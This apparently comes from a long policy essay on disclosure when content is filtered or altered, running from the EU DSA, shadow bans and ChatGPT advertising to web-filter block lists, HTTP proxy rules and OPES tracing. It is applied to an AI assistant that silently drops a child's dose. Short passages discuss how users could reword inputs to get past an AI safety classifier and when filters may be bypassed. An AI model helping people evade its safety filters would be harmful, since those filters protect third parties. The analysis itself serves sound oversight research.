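A service doesn't have to provide a statement if it has no contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material, which in practice means spam. The second exception reflects a limited form of Anthropic's argument for the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, that notices help people get around a rule, but it removes the notice only for a defined kind of abuse.

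Only the person who posted the material receives the statement, so even readers who were looking for the missing post do not get it.

### What the Transparency Database shows

All but small online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. The database is probably the largest collection of records about individual acts of filtering.

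Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined all 353 million entries that the eight largest social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the entries across platforms and with the separate transparency reports that the same companies had published. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure, and a considerable share of their data was inconsistent. X's data had the most inconsistencies. Part of the problem was the structure itself, which did not fully fit what platforms needed to report.

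Kaushal and colleagues (2024) studied a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023 and found that platforms based most of their decisions on their own terms of service and rarely cited a law. This matters to anyone contesting a decision, because a company can change its terms far more easily than a government can change a statute.

Some fields in the original format were optional, so an empty field could mean that nothing applied or that the platform had omitted the information. Two companies could also put the same kind of post in different categories. The Commission has since introduced common templates for the transparency reports and aligned the database's categories with them, which should make comparisons easier.

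The most serious gap is that the database does not contain the posts, and a common format can't fix that. A researcher can count how many videos a platform removed for self-harm and how often the decision was automated, but can't judge whether any removal was right. A public database of AI filter events would have the same limit if it left out the deleted text to protect privacy.

The comparison with the companies' own reports is the part of this work that applies best to AI assistants. X's entries looked acceptable until the researchers compared them with a second account of the same activity. An auditor of an assistant could similarly compare the filter events in the provider's totals with the codes the hospital's own software received.

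### A shadow ban in court

A platform "shadow bans" users when it makes their posts or accounts harder to find without telling them. X did this to Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, in late 2023. He had posted about a European Commission proposal against child sexual abuse material, and X's automated systems wrongly flagged a post and limited his account's visibility. Mekić found out because other people had trouble finding him through X's search. X replied to his enquiries without properly explaining the restriction, which it later lifted.

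He sued X in two cases, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled largely in his favour in July 2024. In one, the court found that X had broken the DSA by failing to give him an adequate statement of reasons and an effective point of contact. It also refused to let X rely on a broad contract term allowing it to restrict accounts. In the other, the court ordered X under EU data protection law to give him more information about the automated decisions that had affected him, despite X's appeal to trade secrets.

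The rulings confirm that Article 17 covers restrictions a user can't see, but such restrictions can easily go unnoticed. Mekić learned of his because friends searched for his name, and he had the expertise and persistence to bring two lawsuits. Most people with a mistaken shadow ban would have assumed that their posts had become less interesting.

A pharmacist who receives an answer the system has weakened is worse off than Mekić, because other X users can check for a shadow ban by searching for the account. Only the pharmacist sees the answer, and comparing it with a colleague's answer to the same question may not reveal the weakening, since the two can differ by chance alone.

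### What regulators and readers of code learned about X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, in the first decision of its kind under the DSA. It found that X's blue check marks deceived users about which accounts were verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The last two breaches made it harder for outsiders to see what the service does. The decision did not settle how X's ranking works. In January 2026 the Commission widened its separate inquiry into the recommender system to include X's move to ranking by Grok.

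Enforcement of the DSA is slow, but it has led to fines. These had reached €870 million by the end of August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026), and €550 million of that came from one decision against AliExpress in July.

X has also disclosed something that no law required. In March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it published much of the code for its feed. For each post, a model predicted how likely the user was to respond in various ways, and the system added up the predictions with a weight for each:

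score = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of response i and wᵢ its weight. The published weights included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report of abuse. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32. If it also had a 0.1% chance of a report, it would lose 0.369 and end up below zero.

People learned more from this than they would have from a list of main parameters, because a statement that "likes, replies and reports" affect the ranking is true of almost any set of weights. But Twitter said that it adjusted the weights from time to time, and it did not release the trained model that produced the probabilities. Without the current weights and the model, nobody could calculate why a particular post had dropped. Bekavac and Mayer later had the same problem with X's newer code.

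Readers also found labels in the code that marked whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter said it used these only to measure how changes affected different groups, and it removed them. Readers could not tell from the code alone what the labels did, so they had to rely on the company's word or on data from the live system.

### A list, a post and an answer

A ranked list shows only part of how a search engine works, but it lets people find pages that the engine ranked low. A publisher can search for its own page and find it in fortieth place, and a user who distrusts the first three results can scroll down. An AI assistant's answer includes no such list and doesn't show which pages were rejected during retrieval.

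The assistant also puts the selected material into words, which a search engine mostly leaves to others. If an answer about two painkillers spends four sentences on one drug's side effects and half a sentence on the other's, the imbalance could come from the ranking, the passages or the model. Article 27 is based on the assumption that a company can describe its selection separately from the writing, because posts on a social network exist before the system ranks them.

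Article 17 depends on the author of a deleted post, who knows what it said and usually wants it back. Because the article applies to information that users supply, on the most natural reading it doesn't cover a sentence that the assistant wrote and its own filter removed. The pharmacist has the strongest interest in that sentence but never saw it. A publisher whose page the assistant ignored also has an interest, but doesn't know that anyone asked the assistant a question.

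Assistants are easier to regulate than platforms in one respect. A platform has to find the author of a post and send a message, but an assistant is already talking to the person who needs the notice and can add a line at the end of its answer with almost no extra effort.

### Payment for words

The FTC's labels rely on paid results being separate items that a company can mark. Camargo describes a form of advertising that has no such item, which he calls "probability placement". The provider sells a higher probability that its general-purpose assistant will mention a product, call it reliable, or bring up the faults of competing products, all in the assistant's usual voice. Camargo distinguishes this from "token auctions", an earlier proposal by Dütting and colleagues in which advertisers openly bid to influence the wording of text that everyone knows is advertising.

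Suppose an assistant would recommend each of three equally good thermometers a third of the time. A steering rule that adds 0.5 to one thermometer's score multiplies its weight by e⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.65 and raises its share of recommendations to 1.65/3.65 ≈ 45%. An auditor who knew that the fair share was a third would need about 130 answers to detect the change, at the same error rates as in the earlier tests of openings.

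Nobody knows what share of recommendations each product should fairly get. Real products differ, and an assistant may favour one thermometer because its reviews were better. Camargo suggests asking mirrored questions, such as "Compare A with B" and "Compare B with A", and testing whether the preference persists. This removes the effect of word order, and better versions of the test would also hold the products' qualities constant. A preference that persists doesn't prove that anyone paid for it, but it is a reason to ask for the provider's steering settings and contracts.

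He proposes that users should be able to distinguish sponsored influence from the rest of the system's answer. The principle is good but hard to apply when payment changes the model's word probabilities, because that affects every word a little. The label would have to cover the whole answer, with wording such as "The maker of one of these products paid to influence this recommendation." Few companies would want to print that, so in practice they would probably either keep payment out of the wording altogether or hide it.

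### Advertising in ChatGPT

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says it has chosen not to let ads influence answers. It also says that ads carry a "sponsored" label and appear visually separate from the answer. People on the free tier and the cheap Go plan see them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, the system chooses ads to fit the current conversation and can also use the user's wider history, depending on the country and the user's settings.

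EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes an advertising system that runs separately from the one that writes the reply, so a fault in the advertising service doesn't delay the answer. One part of the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers, and looks for ads that match. A language model also reads the chat and selects candidate ads.

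That design is reassuring because it keeps ads out of the assembled context, so they can't affect the answer that way. But the stated reason for it is speed, and a commercial agreement could still influence which products retrieval returns or how the model ranks them. Users have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that none does.

Whether the labels are clear enough is disputed. The blog Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* calls the ads "barely-distinguished" and compares them unfavourably with the way Google used to mark its own. A newer format is much harder to mistake for the answer. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced in October that ChatGPT would show visual ads during image generation. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) describes a version with the headline "Here's an ad while we create your image". The ad disappears when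 the image is ready, so a user who wants to complain about it later will need a screenshot.

Product recommendations are harder to classify than ads. When someone asks for a child's thermometer, ChatGPT can show products with prices and sellers. OpenAI used to say on a help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, that it selected these results independently and that they were not ads, "nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". In November 2026, observers noticed that this statement was gone. OpenAI now says on the page that product results are not ads and refers readers to a description of how it selects them.

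Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* takes the change as a sign that partnerships may influence results. AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* calls this the cynical interpretation, and adds that AI companies have so far hesitated to let brands pay directly for a better profile. The edit shows that OpenAI no longer makes a particular promise on that page, but it is not evidence that partnerships have affected any results. Still, "not an ad" and "not influenced by a partner" are different claims, and the new page tells users nothing about the second.

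The new description reads much like one written for Article 5. It lists price, availability, quality and whether the merchant makes the product or is its main seller as factors in ranking merchants. For products, it lists the user's query, stored memories, data from sellers and other third parties, and answers that the model drafts before it searches. Under the Commission's guidelines, a partnership that improves a company's position would count as indirect payment, and the description would have to mention it. The regulation and the DSA define a search engine in nearly the same words, so OpenAI would probably struggle to argue that Article 5 doesn't cover ChatGPT's search.

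Pressure to sell influence over AI answers also comes from outside the AI companies. AdExchanger describes an Amazon product called Conversational Briefs that lets brands pay to affect relevant AI search outputs. If a company pays a website or data supplier for material that an assistant later retrieves, the assistant's provider may receive no money and be unaware of the payment. No label on the assistant's side would reveal the payment, but a list of sources would at least show where the material came from.

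### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, the first AI chatbot with that status. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and lawyers had disagreed about whether software that writes an answer instead of returning links qualifies. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it does, because classification should depend on what the service does for its users. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) proposed treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, since people can also build and use custom applications on it.

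The European Commission called ChatGPT a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it answers questions "including by searching the web" (quoted in Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, 2026). OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search in the EU, more than three times the threshold for a very large online search engine. The extra duties for that category apply to ChatGPT by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

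OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for a yearly outside audit, and give regulators and vetted researchers access to data. If it uses a recommender system, it must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. It must also keep a public archive of its ads. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT's image generation feature* reports that the archive must hold each ad for a year with its sponsor, duration, target audience and reach. The archive would record the ads that vanish when an image is ready, but it would not reveal paid influence on ChatGPT's wording, because there would be no ad to archive.

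The choice of category affects which DSA rules apply. The ban on targeting ads using sensitive data, such as health data, covers online platforms, and TechCentral.ie notes that ChatGPT may escape it as a search engine. The articles that would help an individual user most may not apply either. Article 27 covers online platforms and Article 17 covers hosting services, and lawyers dispute whether a search engine counts as a hosting service. The designation therefore helps regulators and researchers considerably but gives a pharmacist little to use when an answer goes wrong.

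It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover, since many conversations never search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. Even on a narrower reading, they expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. The narrower reading would include the query rewriter and retrieval, but it might exclude the system prompt and output filter in conversations that don't use search.

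The published reports may do little to explain how the system works. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe this year's reports from other companies as legalistic, long and often hard to understand, and note that they don't establish whether a service keeps its users safe. Auditors sometimes disagree with the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running, after rejecting its reasons for not checking ages across the site. The second rating also shows that failing an audit doesn't by itself make a company change what it does.

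Researchers' access to data looks more promising. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using the vetted route to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. The lighter route, which covers data that is public on a service's interface, will yield less from ChatGPT than from a social network because most conversations are private. Under the vetted route, a team studying risks to public health could ask OpenAI for the search queries, retrieved pages and rejected results behind a sample of answers about children's medicines. If OpenAI provided them, outsiders could check for the first time how often the right page was available but the assistant did not use it.

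## Disclosure by content filters and network intermediaries

Web filters and proxies act on messages passing between two other parties, as most stages of an AI pipeline do, whereas search engines and social networks choose from material they hold. A web filter blocks pages on a school, office or library network. A proxy fetches pages for its users and may shrink, translate or scan them on the way. Since about 2000, regulators and engineers have argued about what such programs should disclose, and some of the rules they wrote are more exact than anything in the EU AI Act.

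### Secret block lists

Commercial filters compared each web address with an encrypted list of sites that the filter's maker considered objectionable. Critics suspected that these lists included many harmless sites, but breaking the encryption to check could violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law against circumventing the locks on copyrighted works. The law allows three-year exemptions. One of the first two, dating from October 2000, let people decrypt the lists, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*.

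In 2003, makers of content filters opposed a new exemption from the DMCA. In *Joint Reply Comments*, Burt (2003) argued on behalf of N2H2 and other makers that they had economic and social reasons not to publish their whole databases, and that anyone could look up single addresses for free or install a trial copy. Finkelstein, who was not a lawyer and represented only himself, wrote in *Plea For A DMCA Exemption* that the lists were far harder to study without access to them.

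The U.S. Copyright Office's *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights* (2003) found that looking up about a hundred addresses was no substitute for reading a filter's whole list of blocked sites. If a filter wrongly blocks one harmless site in 1,000, a tester who looks up 100 harmless sites has a 90% chance of finding no error, yet the filter would block 1,000 of every million harmless sites.

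The Office accepted that very few people would decrypt a list, but expected the public to benefit from what those few published. It also thought that filter makers cared more about blocking enough than about blocking accurately, and that the market could correct only the errors people knew about. It answered the objection that disclosure would weaken the filters by saying that a filter keeps blocking a site even if the user knows the site is on the list. One maker had even posted addresses it blocked to show what a competitor had missed.

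That reply applies only partly to an AI classifier. A pupil who learns that an address is on the list still can't open it from the school's computer, but a user who learns which wording triggers a classifier can choose other words. The 2003 exemption excluded the lists in antivirus, firewall and anti-spam software, which would have been obviously useful to adversaries. AI safety filters also have adversaries, so the precedent supports disclosing what a filter blocks more strongly than disclosing how a classifier recognises it.

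The exemption lapsed in 2006. In *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights in RM 2005-11*, Peters (2006), who headed the Copyright Office, explained that supporters had to prove their case afresh every three years and had offered only the evidence from 2003. Finkelstein had given up decrypting lists, and the one witness in favour knew of nobody using the exemption. Peters did not find that the lists had become more accurate or easier to inspect. The public lost a right of inspection largely because one volunteer had stopped using it. A duty on filter makers to disclose their lists would not have depended on him.

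A similar exemption would help researchers less with AI. Filtering software stored its encrypted list on the customer's computer, where researchers could try to decrypt it. An AI provider's classifier usually runs on the provider's servers, so outsiders would have no copy to examine even if they were allowed to bypass its protections. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office refused an exemption for AI security research.

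### A false "not found"

A web filter can also make a block look like an ordinary error. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity funded by the internet industry, supplies internet providers with a confidential list of pages that show child sexual abuse. In December 2008 it added Wikipedia's article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, because the cover showed a naked girl. Several large providers then blocked the page. Some returned "404 Not Found", the error for a page that doesn't exist, while at least one told its customers it had blocked the page and why.

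To block one article, providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few proxies, so a large number of readers reached the site from a handful of IP addresses. Wikipedia's editors could no longer tell a vandal from everyone else behind the same proxy, and many British users couldn't edit without an account. A notice on the blocked page would not have explained this side effect. The foundation took the article off its list after four days, citing the image's age and wide availability.

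A false 404 leads readers to complain to the wrong party. A reader who believed this one would have blamed Wikipedia, which had not deleted the page and could not have restored it. Readers could have found out that the article existed by asking customers of other providers, but the pharmacist asking about a 20 kg child has no second copy of the answer to compare.

*An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles* (Bray, 2016) defines status 451, which a server returns when it denies access because of a legal demand. The response should explain who made the demand, under which law, and which people and pages it covers. It should also include a "blocked-by" link that identifies whoever carries out the block, as opposed to whoever ordered it.

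These are recommendations, and Bray warns that users can't rely on the code, because some authorities will forbid a server to reveal the demand. In its best-known uses, websites return the code themselves. GitHub returns it for some projects it has taken down after copyright complaints. In 2018 some US newspapers returned it to readers in the EU because of the new data protection law, although nobody had ordered them to block anyone. Blocks by internet providers inspired the idea, but providers can seldom use the code today because most web traffic is encrypted. A provider can cut an encrypted connection but can't insert a page that explains why.

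### What proxies must add to a message

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, also has rules for proxies, currently set out in *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022). A proxy must add an entry to the Via field of each message it forwards, giving its name and the version of HTTP in which it received the message. An organisation may use pseudonyms to hide its machines' names. It may also merge several entries into one if all the machines belong to it, already have pseudonyms and received the message in the same version of HTTP.

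Suppose the pharmacist opens a monograph through the internet provider's proxy and then two proxies run by the hospital, one of which shrinks the images. The response could begin like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 203 Non-Authoritative Information
Via: 1.1 proxy.example.net, 1.1 hospital
Content-Type: text/html
```

The entries are in the order the proxies received the page, and "hospital" is a pseudonym for both of the hospital's machines. Status 203 replaces the usual 200 ("OK") and means that a proxy changed what the original server sent. The pharmacist's software can detect from these lines that two organisations handled the page and that something in it changed, but not which organisation changed it or what changed.

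The Via entry is required, but the 203 is optional. Until 2022, a proxy that changed the content also had to add a warning with the code 214, "Transformation Applied". web.nodejs.cn's *203 Non-Authoritative Information* points out that this warning had an advantage over 203 because it could accompany a response with any status. The 2022 revision dropped these warnings because few programs produced them or displayed them to users. AI notices that exist only in the response data also risk being rarely produced or displayed.

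A server can also forbid changes to a page by marking it "no-transform". A proxy must then leave the content as it is, though it can still refuse to deliver the page. *The Proxy-Status HTTP Response Header Field* (Sikora, 2022) describes a field in which an intermediary can report how it handled a response, including any error it generated itself. Such a field could have shown a reader in 2008 that the "not found" error came from the provider, not Wikipedia.

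### Conditions for altering content in transit

The closest precedent for an AI pipeline is Open Pluggable Edge Services (OPES), a scheme that engineers proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force around 2000. Programs inside the network would scan pages for viruses, translate them, adapt them to slow connections or insert local news. One critic called the idea "deeply evil". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US campaign group, warned that it could make it easier to censor pages without users' knowledge.

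Floyd and Daigle (2002), in *IAB Architectural and Policy Considerations for Open Pluggable Edge Services*, set nine conditions on behalf of the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the task force. Three concern web addresses. The other six require the following:

- Either the user or the content provider must explicitly authorise each service.
- The user's software must address the intermediary openly, so that it can't intercept traffic unannounced.
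- The system must help content providers detect and respond to harmful changes made on the user's behalf.
- It must help users detect what intermediaries do.
- If the provider offers an unaltered version, the system must not prevent users from getting it.
- Users must be able to find out an intermediary's privacy policy.

Consent from one side was therefore necessary but not sufficient. Floyd and Daigle explain why with the example of a user who requests a security expert's paper about viruses and learns that a virus scanner has rejected it. The paper may contain a virus, either by accident or because the author planted one. The scanner may have mistaken a paper about viruses for a virus, or someone may have tampered with it so that it rejects everything by this author. The user can't tell which of these happened, and the author, who has the best reason to investigate, may never learn of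 the rejection. An output filter that mistakes a drug's maximum dose for advice on self-harm makes the same kind of error as a scanner that mistakes a paper about viruses for a virus.

They also considered comparing the page before and after the service, but found this imprecise because a page can change between two requests. Generated answers vary far more, so the comparison is even less precise for them.

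Notices would help virus writers test their work against the scanner. Floyd and Daigle considered this acceptable because virus writers would test anyway. Anthropic made the opposite judgement when it first hid the safeguard in Claude Fable 5. The cases differ somewhat because the scanner in the example only adds to the protection on the user's own computer, whereas an AI provider's filter may be the main barrier. Still, engineers had weighed the risk of such testing two decades earlier and preferred notice.

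### What had to be traceable

Two years later, Barbir (2004), in *Open Pluggable Edge Services (OPES) Entities and End Points Communication*, turned these conditions into rules for a trace, which is information in the message about whoever adapted it. The rules are stricter at some levels than at others. In these rules, "should" means that an operator must comply or have a reason not to.

| Level | Duty to appear in the trace | Equivalent for the pharmacist's answer |
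|---|---|---|
| System: everything that one side has authorised to process the message | Must | The hospital with its contractors, or the provider with its own |
| Processor: a component that runs services | Should | A server that runs several stages |
| Service: one kind of change, such as translation | May | One stage, such as the output filter |

Only the system as a whole had to be traceable. Since a message has two ends, at most two systems can handle it, one for each side. Under this model, the pharmacist's answer would need two entries, one for the hospital and one for the provider, regardless of how many stages each used. Each entry had to contain a unique identifier, the system's effect on links within and between documents, and its privacy policy, including who was responsible for that policy. The entry should also let the technical contact identify the processors involved.

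Barbir compares a good trace to a trouble ticket with the address already printed on it. Users don't need to understand the details. They pass the ticket to the administrator, who decodes it and solves the problem. This division of labour is sensible in the case of the deleted dose, where the pharmacist would forward two identifiers and the technicians would use them to find the filter's records.

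The ticket is useful only if the administrators have kept those records and the user has noticed a problem. If the hospital's system adds instructions to every question, its entry will accompany every answer, whether or not the answer includes the dose. Barbir warns that a compromised machine could insert trace entries for services that never ran, and advises operators to verify who added each entry.

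The scheme did not come into wide use, so few people ever tested its carefully argued tracing rules in practice. *OPES Treatment of IAB Considerations* (2004) argued that the group had addressed all the board's recommendations, as far as a working group could. The group published a version for HTTP in 2005 and closed a few years later. The spread of encryption probably contributed to the scheme's limited use. Floyd and Daigle had told the group to decide whether its services would work with encryption between the two ends, and once most websites encrypted their pages, a program in the network could alter them only if one end gave it the keys.

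### Four norms and the pharmacist's question

Under all of these rules, an intermediary should announce its presence, mark its alterations, never fake an error, and let users bypass it where possible.

Naming the systems that handled a prompt is a minimal form of disclosure. If the answer lists the hospital's system and the provider's, the pharmacist knows whom to ask about a wrong dose. But if the prompt rewriter drops "20 kg", listing its name at the bottom of the screen doesn't show the pharmacist that the weight is missing.

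Marking alterations would help more, and for the deleted dose even a mark as crude as HTTP status 203, which indicates only that a proxy modified the response, would be enough. But only some stages have an original to alter. For the rewriter it is the question as typed, and for the output filter it is the raw answer. Steering and system prompts have no such original, because the model never wrote the answer it would have given without them. A notice for these stages can state the rule that was in force, but it can't show which words changed.

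The "no-transform" mark could provide a stricter rule for text in which a small omission is dangerous. If the hospital applied it to doses, an output filter could deliver the whole answer or openly withhold it, but could not remove one line and pass on the rest. The pharmacist would sometimes lose harmless advice along with the blocked line, but that seems acceptable on a children's ward, where someone can look up the dose within a minute. Applying the same mark to the numbers in a question would stop the rewriter from dropping the weight.

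An accurate error message takes almost no effort, and both the provider and the hospital have to supply it. The provider may return an accurate code when the input classifier blocks the pharmacist's question, but if the hospital's interface displays "Something went wrong, please try again", the pharmacist may resend the question five times and report a network fault. Deleting a dose without notice is a more serious breach of the same norm.

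An honest message should also distinguish who carried out a block from who ordered it, as status 451 does. In the hospital these may well be different parties, since the cloud company runs the classifier but the hospital may have chosen how strict it is. The technicians need to know who carried out the block in order to investigate. To object, the pharmacist needs to know who ordered it, just as the author of a removed post needs the platform's statement of reasons.

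### Where bypass stops

Barbir's rules required a system to let users bypass its services if an unaltered version of the content was available, so that people could still get usable content when a service failed. If no unaltered version existed, the system had to ignore the bypass request, because even a badly altered page seemed better than an error.

Some AI stages could follow this rule easily. The pharmacist could press a button to search with the exact words typed, or choose a model instead of accepting the router's choice. But skipping a stage can cause problems in later stages. For example, a search engine tuned for short queries may do badly with a long conversational question. Barbir notes that developers rarely test what happens when a vital service disappears.

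A safety filter can't let everyone bypass it, and the OPES rules allowed for this. In Barbir's example, a company pays for virus scanning of all email attachments, and an employee asks to skip it. The operator may ignore the request because its agreement is with the company. Barbir also warns that attackers could use bypass requests to get viruses past a scanner. The rules also required a processor that received a bypass request for a service it didn't recognise to treat it as a request to bypass every applicable service, which would be reckless in an AI pipeline.

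Whether a user should be able to switch off a filter depends on whom the filter protects. A faulty translation service mainly harms the person who asked for the translation, so that person should normally be able to skip it. A filter against instructions for biological weapons protects everyone else from the user, so the user's consent is no reason to switch it off. A self-harm filter is a harder case because it protects users from themselves, and a person in crisis might well switch it off.

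US libraries offer a model for that case. A child protection law requires libraries that receive certain federal funds to install web filters, but patrons can ask to have them disabled. The U.S. Copyright Office noted in 2003 that the Supreme Court considered this an important safety valve. The request goes to a librarian, so the patron doesn't decide alone. A hospital could likewise verify who its pharmacists are and exempt them from the rule about doses, while keeping the filter for patients. The provider would have to support such exemptions, and would have good reason to refuse them for rules about weapons.

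Even without an exemption, the hospital can give staff a way around the assistant by putting a link to the approved monograph beside every answer about a medicine. The output filter doesn't act on the monograph, so the pharmacist could find the dose there while the filter stays on.
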